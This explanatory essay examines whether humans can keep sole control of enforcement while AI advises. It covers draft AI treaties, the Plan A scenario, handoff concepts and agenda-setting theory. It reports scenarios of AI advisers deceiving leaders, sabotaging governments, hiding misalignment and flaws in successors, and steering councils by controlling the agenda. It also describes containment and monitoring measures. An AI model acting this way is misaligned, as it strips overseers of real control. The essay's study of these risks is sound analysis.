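# Can humans keep sole control of enforcement while AI only advises?

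## What it means for AI to advise and humans to enforce

In several plans for handling the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI), AI systems do research, keep watch and give advice, while only people decide when to use force. Suppose, for instance, that most countries have signed a treaty against training AI systems beyond a certain size. An AI system analyses electricity records, satellite images and chip sales, and reports that a data centre is probably training a forbidden new model, although the owner has declared that the centre only runs existing models. A council of human officials must then decide whether to send inspectors, impose sanctions or order a strike on the building, knowing that the AI system may be wrong.

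*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that closely resembles the one imagined here. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) as a threat to human survival. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetical operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, can order the inspection of a suspected site by consensus, and the host state must then give access within 24 hours. If the Council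 finds a violation, it can demand the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attack. The draft differs from the treaty imagined here in one respect, which is that a single member state may take such action as a last resort on credible evidence, and the Council reviews it afterwards.

### What AI does and what people keep

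Much of the work in such a regime is reviewing evidence. Scher and colleagues list inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and repeat runs of declared computations as ways to check what chips are doing. They add satellite surveillance, interviews with researchers and tips from whistleblowers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which does comparable work for nuclear material, already gathers more than a million encrypted records from about 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. AI is well suited to sorting that many records and noticing when two that look harmless are inconsistent with each other.

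Scott Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026) discusses *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended path, which postpones superintelligence until 2040. He describes AI systems that work on making later systems safe and supply forecasts to voters and politicians. They also watch other AI systems and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

Humans keep control of the police who arrest a chip smuggler, the officials who freeze a company's assets, and the armed forces. Humans controlled enforcement in all the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, including the United Nations sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet program that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

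Enforcement here means making others comply by force or the threat of force, and it covers arrest, seizure, sanctions, sabotage and military strikes. An advisory AI researches, monitors, analyses and recommends, but cannot itself start coercive action. An AI that can start such action is an enforcer, even if the action is nonviolent. For example, Scher and colleagues allow for on-chip mechanisms that would let the Council shut down hardware remotely if it could not verify compliance. An AI system able to trigger that shutdown would be an enforcer.

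The line between advising and enforcing matters in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that permission to act directly can change how fast and how far the consequences spread and whether anyone can undo them. It also removes a chance to review the action beforehand, which requiring a human signature restores. They also warn that formal authority doesn't fully show who has influence, since a system without any authority may still sway the person who has it.

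### What would make the arrangement a stable exit

A stable exit is an arrangement that ends the period in which AI development could bring takeover or catastrophe, and that does not decay into another such period. A treaty that holds for eight years and then gives way to a race is not a stable exit, however well it worked until then. Scher and colleagues have a more modest aim for their draft agreement. It has unlimited duration on paper, but they intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One sign of that would be a record of solved problems, going back years, in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Human enforcement might well work until then, but it is a much larger claim that it could work permanently.

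A permanent settlement would have to keep working as AI improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 after little more than four years, so a developer could match a run that the draft now prohibits while staying below the threshold for monitoring. This is why the draft also bans much research on algorithms and lets its technical body revise the thresholds. The AI that advises officials would also become more capable, and officials who can check one system's reports may be unable to check those of its successor.

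Rival states are another source of decay. Alexander notes that the START nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades before they were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. Scher and colleagues try to deter states from leaving by requiring them to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable their large chip clusters. A state that left and then pursued superintelligence would remain open to attack. They concede that deterring withdrawal is difficult, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under sanctions.

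Enforcers can also lose their skill over time. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an online post about putting AI in charge of major decisions, argued that institutions can remain formally intact while losing the competence to take back control. People learn to judge difficult decisions by making them, and officials who only review options prepared by an AI don't get that practice. Their reviews may sound competent long after they have lost the ability to judge. The commenter offered no data, but if this effect is real, it would do the most damage where the AI performs well, because nothing would expose the loss.

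### Handing over without handing over weapons

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft circulated in March 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, distinguishes two ways of handing control to AI that people often conflate. A trust handoff is the point at which AI systems could take over if they chose to, so humans rely on their not choosing to. A decision handoff is the point at which AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if humans still sign them.

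Both handoffs have small everyday versions. A programmer who lets Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, write most of a program is making a trust handoff, because the programmer trusts the tool not to have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice. Later the programmer hands over the decisions too, by no longer choosing how to arrange the files, stating only a general goal, and pressing the tab key to accept every suggestion that does not look absurd within a couple of seconds. Kokotajlo compares the same situation at the scale of a state to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone trying to forecast a war or a tax reform would do better to study the vizier.

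A commenter on the draft suggested a further category, epistemic handoff, in which humans make their own decisions but rely on facts and analyses that AI supplies. The commenter's example was a president who personally decides everything based on briefings from an AI system, an arrangement that began to look like "decision handoff in disguise".

Kokotajlo wanted the vocabulary for an argument that bears on human enforcement. When people are told that their plan amounts to a rapid handover to AI, they tend to answer that the AI will stay in its data centre and humans will make all the important decisions. This answer addresses decisions but not trust. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, the trust handoff comes around September 2027, when a system called Agent-4 is helping to run its company's network security, advising its leaders and designing its own successor. None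 of these tasks involves using force. In the ending where AI takes over, executives and politicians keep arguing and issuing orders for months after the handoff, and their orders are obeyed.

The council from the opening picture could lose control in the same way, even under a treaty that denies AI every weapon and switch. Its members know about the suspect data centre only through the AI's report, and if they have no other reading of the evidence, the epistemic handoff is complete before they meet. If the reports prove right for several years, the members may fall into the habit of approving them. An observer could then best predict where the inspectors will go next by studying the AI rather than the council. The same is true of the vizier, and of the AI systems that the Oversight Committee formally commands in another branch of *AI 2027*. If the same AI also monitors every large cluster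 of chips and does the safety research on its own successor, it could leave a site off the list or build a hidden flaw into the successor, and the council might find out too late. The council would then be relying on the AI's goodwill, even though the soldiers still answered only to humans.

Another commenter found the term "trust handoff" slippery and close to unfalsifiable, pointing out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody describes its shareholders as having handed over trust. The commenter thought it better to ask how much oversight there is, how carefully people have designed the checks, and whether power sits with one AI or with several competing ones. Someone replying for the project liked the analogy and admitted some dissatisfaction with the terms. Kokotajlo's own draft treats both kinds of handoff as matters of degree. The objection weakens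 the case for putting a date on a trust handoff. It matters less for the underlying question of what an unarmed system could bring about if it turned against the people it advises, and the commenter's questions about oversight and concentration of power are a sensible way to start answering that.

### Three conditions for real control

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a usable test of who is in control if a human signature does not settle it. Under this test, people who serve as the safeguard need information good enough to show them that something is wrong, time to react, and a practical way to halt or limit what is happening.

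Other work derives a similar list from the theory of control systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, decide, and intervene, then monitor the effects. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity and reaction time to cope with obstacles. The goals of the parts must also fit those of the whole, a requirement that the shorter list leaves implicit. An advisory AI in effect does the council's sensing. If its aims diverge from the council's, the loop fails at that first step, even if every later human step goes as planned.

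To have enough information, the council must be able to tell a false alarm from a true one, and a concealed site from an innocent one, without taking the AI's word for it. To have enough time, it must be able to reach a decision before the forbidden training run finishes. The draft treaty gives an accused state up to five days to explain itself, which Scher and colleagues say may have to be shortened. The means are partly political, because inspections require consensus. China and the United States both sit on the council, so neither can be inspected without its own consent. The means also depend on the adviser. Sienicki and Sienicki mention organisations that keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to carry on without it. A council would be in that position if it distrusted its AI and had no other way to read the data.

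People can be present at every step and still fail the test. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI from public information, cites accounts of officers in a current conflict who took as little as twenty seconds to approve an AI targeting system's outputs, mainly checking a demographic detail. The officers had the formal power to refuse, but they lacked the time to use it well and did not understand how the system had classified its targets.

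Requiring more human approvals does not necessarily give humans more control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who must approve each decision from one who supervises a running system and can step in. A supervisor who can actually monitor the system may provide better oversight than an official who approves everything. The European Union's AI Act is consistent with this view, since it requires that people can oversee high-risk systems "effectively". Plans that reserve enforcement to humans rely on required approval, because no strike or seizure happens without a human order. That order is only a formality unless the person giving it can also monitor the system and step in.

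Diplomats and lawyers have discussed much of this under the name "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it entered United Nations talks on autonomous weapons the following year. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) explain that it requires people to be able to understand what a system is doing, intervene effectively, and answer for the result. The idea has wide support but no agreed definition, and it is not part of international humanitarian law.

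The dispute over human enforcement is about whether people can meet the three conditions and keep meeting them as AI improves. Defenders of the division of labour think well-designed institutions can supply the information, time and means. Some critics expect at least one of these to fail while humans remain formally in charge. Others conclude that AI should eventually hold part of the enforcement power. That would ease the problem of time but make the problem of trust much harder to avoid.

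## The case for keeping force in human hands

Defenders of human enforcement can point to two detailed designs: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *Plan A* projects superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes and recommends delaying it by about ten years, during which governments do all the enforcing.

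### The deal and the chip census

The scenario begins in the late 2020s, when a run of alarming AI releases convinces an American president that the government has lost control. Analysts keep warning that China will take the lead if America slows down alone, so the president proposes joint rules. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that China might agree because its leaders share the American fears about the speed of AI development, social disruption and catastrophe, and because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that American politicians might reject a deal for that same reason, since it would give Chinese firms the time and the published research to catch up. A deal that preserved the American lead, however, would look like containment to Beijing.

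If the two governments do sign, neither will trust the other, so the terms have to make sense even to a government that expects its rival to cheat whenever it can. Plan A bases such terms on control of the chip supply. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The two governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and they post auditors in the factories.

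They then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that are very hard to hide, because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Sales records help them trace most of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find about 98.5 percent of existing chips. The rest could supply a secret AI programme that breaks the agreement, but the Project thinks such a programme would need more than a decade to become decisive.

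The located chips go to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. Monitoring equipment there shows each government what the other's chips are doing. Alexander thinks this equipment would take a year or two to get ready. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from July 2026, puts the initial hardware at a few billion dollars and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 percent.

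*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, gives this part of the plan some outside support. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it found that states could probably verify rules for data-centre AI within a few years if they tried seriously, which none has yet done. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as behind schedule or not started, whereas in the scenario governments go from prototypes to a nearly complete account of the world's chips in about three years.

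### Experts in a locked building

Once the chips are monitored, the governments let AI progress continue up to a limit, which they raise together and by the same amount. Existing companies still train the models and sell access to them. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, the governments stop raising the limit. They then use vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment and most other scientific problems.

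At this stage nobody can be sure that the systems are trustworthy, so safety depends on control, which means holding them where they could do little damage even if they tried. The network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves for storage devices. Models from rival companies and countries monitor one another. Human attackers, and AI systems playing the part of traitors, test the defences. Researchers also build some misaligned models, under very strict conditions, to see how they behave. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

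The plan therefore needs a level of ability at which AI is good enough to do the research but still weak enough to contain. The AI Futures Project conceded in a reply to readers that if containment fails before AI reaches the level of top experts, governments would have to stop at whatever lower level still allows containment. The reader who prompted this reply doubted that people could live with millions of human-level AIs for ten years and still have a choice about handing over power. Stopping at a lower level addresses the risk of escape, but it does less about human dependence on AI, which could grow even if no system escaped.

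### Forecasters for voters and officials

Plan A requires governments to make a long series of good decisions, and it acknowledges that this looks optimistic. It relies on AI to improve public reasoning. In its scenario, today's forecasting tools develop into many AI advisers that voters, politicians and journalists consult about where a policy is likely to lead. If those advisers have earned trust, they could persuade an electorate that a policy requiring sacrifice will be worthwhile, or that the alternative is disaster.

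Others had made similar proposals. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argued that AI able to do nearly all economic work would also change how a society discovers facts, makes forecasts and spreads information, so it is worth steering that change early. *The Near-Term Potential of AI Forecasting* recommended having many AI systems work together on one tested body of knowledge, open to everyone as a public good, instead of copying today's prediction markets.

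Early versions of advisory AI already exist. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking a tool from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the tool had started three subordinate AI agents and read sixteen web sources.

Public forecasts would give a council judging a suspected violation a reading of the evidence that doesn't come from its official adviser. Outsiders could also score the forecasts. But scoring works best on questions that resolve soon and often, and a forecast that a treaty will prevent a catastrophe in 2045 cannot be scored in time to be useful.

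### Who decides, and what they can do

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the others watch, and there is no world regulator. The rules emerge from "total research transparency," under which companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters but keep customers' conversations private. *Total Research Transparency Would Be Nice* describes this as central to the plan because it lets outsiders identify a dangerous practice and press for a ban.

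The AI Futures Project illustrates this with an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Researchers elsewhere notice within days and are alarmed, because safety testing assumes that a model won't gain new abilities after release. Chinese regulators think the method is acceptable, but American regulators want it banned. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs were in constant contact even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project.

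The bargaining in Plan A is backed by a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each government can destroy the other's centres with little or no loss of life. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. If China catches America cheating, it can stop the messages and bomb the buildings, and America can do the same to China. An earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, used the same logic: states would sabotage any rival that made a bid for AI dominance. Under Plan A, people decide whether a breach has occurred and whether to retaliate.

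The humans who control the force have very little to guide them when they use it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan explains the destruction in detail but offers no procedure for settling a dispute beforehand. In nuclear deterrence, both sides knew that radar stations could show a launch. The equivalent signal for AI would be a verdict from experts who are known for disagreeing. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, and that transparency plus muddling through would still be an improvement on the present. That may be true, but there would still be no agreed rule for using force.

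### The MIRI draft: stop, then enforce

The treaty by Scher and colleagues is stronger on this point because it has an international technical body do the monitoring and its Executive Council judge breaches. In Plan A, something counts as a breach if the stronger governments can get the others to treat it as one.

The two designs also differ in how capable they let AI become. The draft stops progress towards superintelligence, so the AI advising its Council would stay close to the level AI had reached when the treaty took effect, and officials could spend years learning where such a system goes wrong. Under Plan A, they would have to check an adviser that improves until it equals the best experts in every field. For anyone who worries that human control will become nominal, this is a large advantage of the draft, provided that the ban on algorithmic research holds.

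A frozen adviser gives less help with alignment, and the halt may have to last much longer. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubts that the help would be worth having. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as calling the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but Soares expects people who use AI to work on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he expects people to push on regardless. He hopes Plan A would produce enough evidence to convince leaders to shut AI development down.

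A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a halt because they had much more faith in governments' ability to control chip factories and the machines inside them, which are physical objects, than to control ideas. The reader imagined an American AI safety agency with 200 employees, 50 of whom had joined because an offshore computing cluster was harming fish. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its model slightly smarter. By the time the agency raises the matter with its Indian counterpart, two American companies have copied the method, and the president is busy with a war and a speech about the fish. The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the chip supply might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then give its owner a bigger advantage, because nobody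 else would have many.

Like the draft treaty, Plan A does not make human enforcement permanent. Its governments give aligned AI the final say over weapons in about 2040. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. But Friedman reports that Plan A puts the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at 48 percent.

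### An adviser without goals

One way to avoid the risk of an AI adviser pursuing its own goals is to build one that has none. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop it. A Scientist AI would only explain what it observes and answer questions about it, unlike the agents that most leading AI companies are building, which plan and act in pursuit of goals.

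The system combines a world model, which generates theories that could account for the data, with an inference system, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Because several theories usually fit, the system is supposed to keep all the plausible ones and weight them, which should prevent it from sounding certain when the evidence is weak. It also distinguishes between whether someone made a claim and whether the claim is true. If an owner declared that a data centre runs only existing models, the system would treat the declaration as evidence of what the owner wants inspectors to believe, and perhaps as weak evidence of what the centre runs.

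Suppose a council asks such a system about the suspect data centre, and 5 percent of similar centres turn out to be training forbidden models. The centre's power use follows a pattern ten times as likely during training as during ordinary use. This raises the odds of a violation from 1:19 to 10:19, or a probability of about 34 percent, which would justify an inspection but hardly an air strike. If delivery records then show something five times as likely under training, the odds rise to 50:19 and the probability to about 72 percent. This holds only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the owner has tampered with both, or a rival government has planted both, the second adds nothing. The council could follow this reasoning and dispute each number in it, which it could not do with a bare recommendation.

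Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is above a set threshold. This goes slightly beyond advice, although the guardrail would block only the actions of other AI systems.

The Scientist AI design is still a research programme, and nobody has shown that a system can reach expert ability without picking up goals. Users could also turn it into an agent quite easily, by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some aim and then carrying out the answers. A Scientist AI would remove the danger that comes from an adviser having its own goals, but people could still use its advice for harmful ends.

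### What human hands are supposed to add

An AI system that cannot order a strike has to persuade someone who can, using words or figures that others can examine. This gives people a chance to catch a misaligned adviser. Plan A increases that chance by spreading expert-level AI across several companies and countries, so that a government can show the same evidence to competing systems. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish exactly what values they train into their models, which he compares to the ingredient label on food.

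The safeguard depends on the advisers being different from one another. If they all learned from similar data by similar methods, they could share a flaw, and their agreement would then prove little. Kokotajlo himself worries that a slight bias in chatbots could swing elections without anyone detecting it. The argument also doesn't cover a hidden flaw that an AI system builds into its successor, since that requires no persuasion.

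Defenders also expect mistakes to stay reversible if a person must approve each use of force, because each approval is a chance to stop. Officials can lift sanctions, unfreeze assets and release a suspect. Plan A makes reversibility one of its four principles, and destroying new data centres if the deal fails is meant to return everyone roughly to where they stood before it. But people can't reverse a mistake they haven't noticed, and in Kokotajlo's account of alignment, a capable misaligned system might realise that it was misaligned and conceal this until concealment no longer mattered.

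Some of the plan's steps are also hard to undo. One commenter pointed out that published research can't be withdrawn. Reversing course also gets harder each year. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's stock of computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. To undo that, governments would have to destroy the chip factories and the robots able to rebuild them, which by then would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

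The argument from accountability depends less on technical forecasts. If a minister orders an unjustified raid, a court can demand an explanation, a parliament can remove the minister, and voters can remove the government. These remedies mean little when applied to an AI system. Plan A leaves coercion with national authorities, so people would keep whatever rights and courts they already have. This helps citizens who have working courts much more than those who don't.

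Keeping enforcement in human hands does not guarantee restraint either. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks the plan's controls on computing violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the American constitution, which protect free speech and guard against unreasonable searches. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a similar concern about the plan's limits on private use. Under the plan, consumer services that keep no record of conversations could use the equivalent of only 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while services without that protection could use 100 billion. A scenario author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share for private use. Even so, officials would gain a means of surveillance that few governments have ever had, and they would have to be held accountable for how they used it.

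### The power to refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the argument that bears most directly on weapons. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to fire, civil servants have to process the orders, and workers have to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had tanks in Moscow, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

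Davidson and his co-authors fear that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. A head of state might command military systems built to be loyal to one person. A developer might plant a secret loyalty that no inspector finds, or a small group might keep the most powerful systems to itself. In each case the would-be ruler could replace the people who might have refused. Their refusal matters even more in Plan A's economy, where only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Strikes have lost most of their force, and Kokotajlo warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The consent of human soldiers and police would be among ordinary people's last forms of leverage.

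The argument requires that enough soldiers would refuse unlawful orders and that machines would not. The historical record on soldiers is mixed, since plenty of armies have fired on crowds. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build military AI that obeys the law and will not assist a coup, with independent checks for hidden loyalties. If developers could do that reliably, an automated force might refuse unlawful orders more consistently than frightened conscripts. But nobody can yet verify such AI to the standard that control of an army would demand, and that is the best reason to keep human soldiers, more than any special virtue they have.

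But people who can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one. In March 1914, dozens of British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than act against Ulster unionists, who were preparing to resist Home Rule by force. Parliament was about to pass Home Rule into law, and the government found it could not count on its army to impose it.

An AI treaty would put leaders under the same kind of strain. Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers what China would do if it caught America breaking Plan A's deal. If China carried out its threat, both countries would lose their data centres, which they would keep if it joined the race instead. Retaliation would not help China win, because America could already have copied its new models to safety. A Chinese leader would therefore strike only if firmly convinced that a race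 to superintelligence was intolerably dangerous for everyone, and that belief could fade as leaders and public opinion change. Forethought says Nvidia lobbied successfully to remove American export controls on its chips, and expects far heavier pressure against destroying most of an economy. It tentatively suggests letting highly reliable AI carry out the strike without human approval.

A government that accepted this suggestion would make its threat more credible but give up the possibility of refusal, which protects its own citizens. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm a refusal would do. When a unit declines to raid a data centre, the government can explain itself, convince a court and send another unit. The delay does little harm if the forbidden training run still has months to go, but if the run will finish within days, one officer's conscientious refusal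 could defeat the treaty.

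## The case that human control would become nominal

Critics who expect human control to become nominal argue that whoever supplies leaders with facts and possible responses can decide the outcome without commanding anyone. Officers can refuse orders, but only once someone has decided to give them. In Kokotajlo's analogy, a vizier needs no troops to control a child king who learns from him which neighbour is arming, which general is loyal and which three responses are worth considering. The king can still overrule the vizier but stops doing so.

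### A committee that stops objecting

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* imagines this happening to a superpower. An American company builds a series of AI systems, Safer-1 to Safer-4, under the control of an Oversight Committee that includes the President and several of his allies. By February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 think at 75 times human speed and keep reports ready on the hundred questions they expect leaders to ask next. At a summit with China in June, some American delegates wear earpieces that relay advice from Safer-4, while the Chinese delegates consult their own system, DeepCent-2, on laptops. The AI systems steer the talks, leaving the delegates to observe the formalities. In July the two systems work out a peace treaty between themselves. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, which agrees to the treaty.

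According to *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the Committee could have refused, but its members had learned that objecting only wasted time. Whenever they had objected to one of Safer-4's proposals, the system had patiently explained why they were wrong, and eventually they had agreed and approved it.

Safer-4 is honest with the Committee and obeys it, so the members lose their influence without being deceived. The Chinese leaders go through much the same steps with an adviser that is betraying them. DeepCent-2 gives them a cover story about the treaty, and when protests break out in China around 2030, the government's own AI systems sabotage the attempts to suppress them. Until then, neither government could have told from its own experience which kind of adviser it had. Both had useful advice, a popular treaty, and plenty of evidence that their system was trustworthy. The Americans also had safety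 tests and a written argument that Safer-4 was safe, but AI systems had produced most of both.

A scenario is not evidence that real officials would behave like this. Safer-4 also has a growing robot army, which a plan for human enforcement would forbid. But its influence over the Committee comes from being right more often than the members are, so it doesn't need the army to win them over.

An AI can be right about the facts and still have different aims from the people it advises. Kokotajlo compares an honest AI to a candidate for chief executive of a charity who would never lie to the board or resist dismissal, but who has different values and a different attitude to risk. The board could receive truthful reports every month and still see the charity become something it never wanted. Likewise, a council's AI adviser might report every fact correctly but treat a month's delay as more serious,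 or a wrongly bombed building as less serious, than the members would. Those judgements would affect which findings it put first in the briefing and which responses it presented as realistic.

### Counting the people who decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research institute, try to make such losses measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. In that theory, some members of a body form a decisive coalition if the body adopts whatever they all want, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

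A council of five officials that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each possible group of three. Adding the groups of four and the full council gives sixteen decisive coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

They describe three ways AI could change these numbers. Human disenfranchisement removes people from the decision. If two of the five officials lose their seats, two people can make a decision that used to take three. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a place in the deciding group. If AI systems take over two of the five seats, a minimal coalition still has three members, but only one of the ten possible trios is entirely human, and the two AI systems need only one official's support to win any vote. Under agenda control, people keep all five seats,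 but AI shapes which alternatives they consider.

Reserving enforcement to humans keeps AI systems out of the voting seats and ensures that at least one person has to sign. It does not prevent an AI adviser from controlling the agenda, and an auditor who counted only the seats would miss that control. The auditor would have to count the adviser as a gatekeeper. If five officials decide by majority vote but can adopt only options the adviser has listed, the smallest coalitions able to adopt an option each consist of three officials and the adviser. The adviser belongs to all ten of these coalitions, while each official belongs to only six.

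The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice and nobody outside it has any influence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never leave that state. AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from institutions that had come to rely on it would be costly and complicated. A junta of three generals who must all agree, and who answer to nobody, would also meet the mathematical condition for this state, so an auditor has to check who is in the last coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

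Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields, including military ones. They also recommend regular measurement, because no single change is likely to look catastrophic. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same problem in armed forces, where people may cede authority before anyone notices the small losses of control that led to it. Boudreaux would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because officials who never overrule the AI may have stopped thinking about its advice or may be getting excellent advice.

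### How the order of votes can decide the result

Suppose three officials are choosing among an inspection, sanctions and a strike in response to the suspect data centre. The first official is cautious and ranks them in that order. The second thinks an inspection would only give the owner time to hide the evidence, and prefers sanctions, then a strike, then an inspection. The third thinks sanctions never work, and prefers a strike, then an inspection, then sanctions.

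Each official ranks the options consistently, but the group's preferences form a cycle. Two of the three prefer an inspection to sanctions, two prefer sanctions to a strike, and two prefer a strike to an inspection. The adviser suggests voting between two of the options, then between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or strike | Sanctions | Sanctions or inspection | Inspection |
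| Inspection or strike | Strike | Strike or sanctions | Sanctions |
| Inspection or sanctions | Inspection | Inspection or strike | Strike |

The option held back until the second vote always wins. An adviser who knows the officials' rankings can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes, and the minutes will show two proper majority votes. Even an honest adviser with no preference determines the result by suggesting an order, because the officials have to vote in some order.

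The adviser can still steer officials who look ahead. With the order in the first row, they would see that choosing sanctions leads to an inspection, because inspection wins the second vote, while choosing a strike leads to a strike. Two of them prefer the strike, so it wins. Foresight changes which order produces which result, but an adviser who expects it can still get any of the three results by choosing the order.

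*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. Earlier work had suggested that voters with foresight could restrain an agenda setter who had to fix the sequence of proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, as happens in many committees. In their main example, the setter likes w best and z least of four options, and the group starts at z. The setter proposes y, then x, then w, and a majority approves each change.

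With one set of preferences that fits this example, all three voters prefer z, where they began, to w. Their votes still lead to w, even though they foresee everything. They can't keep z, because a majority would abandon it for y in the last round. If they reject the first proposal, they will end up at x, and two of the three prefer w to x. If the setter had to fix the sequence beforehand, the best obtainable result would be x.

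Under the general theorem, a setter with enough rounds gets their favourite option from any starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable". A problem is manipulable if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. In the standard model, this condition almost always holds when a decision has at least three separate dimensions, such as how severe sanctions are, how long they last and which firms they cover, and it usually fails with only one or two. It also holds when the setter can attach side payments to a proposal.

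A treaty council would meet some of the theorem's conditions better than others. Inspections under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues require consensus, and unanimous preferences can't form a cycle, so the adviser could only move the members to options that all of them liked better. The theorem also depends on a deadline. Other researchers, cited by Ali and colleagues, found that the setter has much less power when a body can reopen the question indefinitely. A forbidden training run does impose a deadline, and in practice the adviser would tell the council when the run is due to finish. Ali and colleagues note that a setter with no natural deadline would benefit from inventing one.

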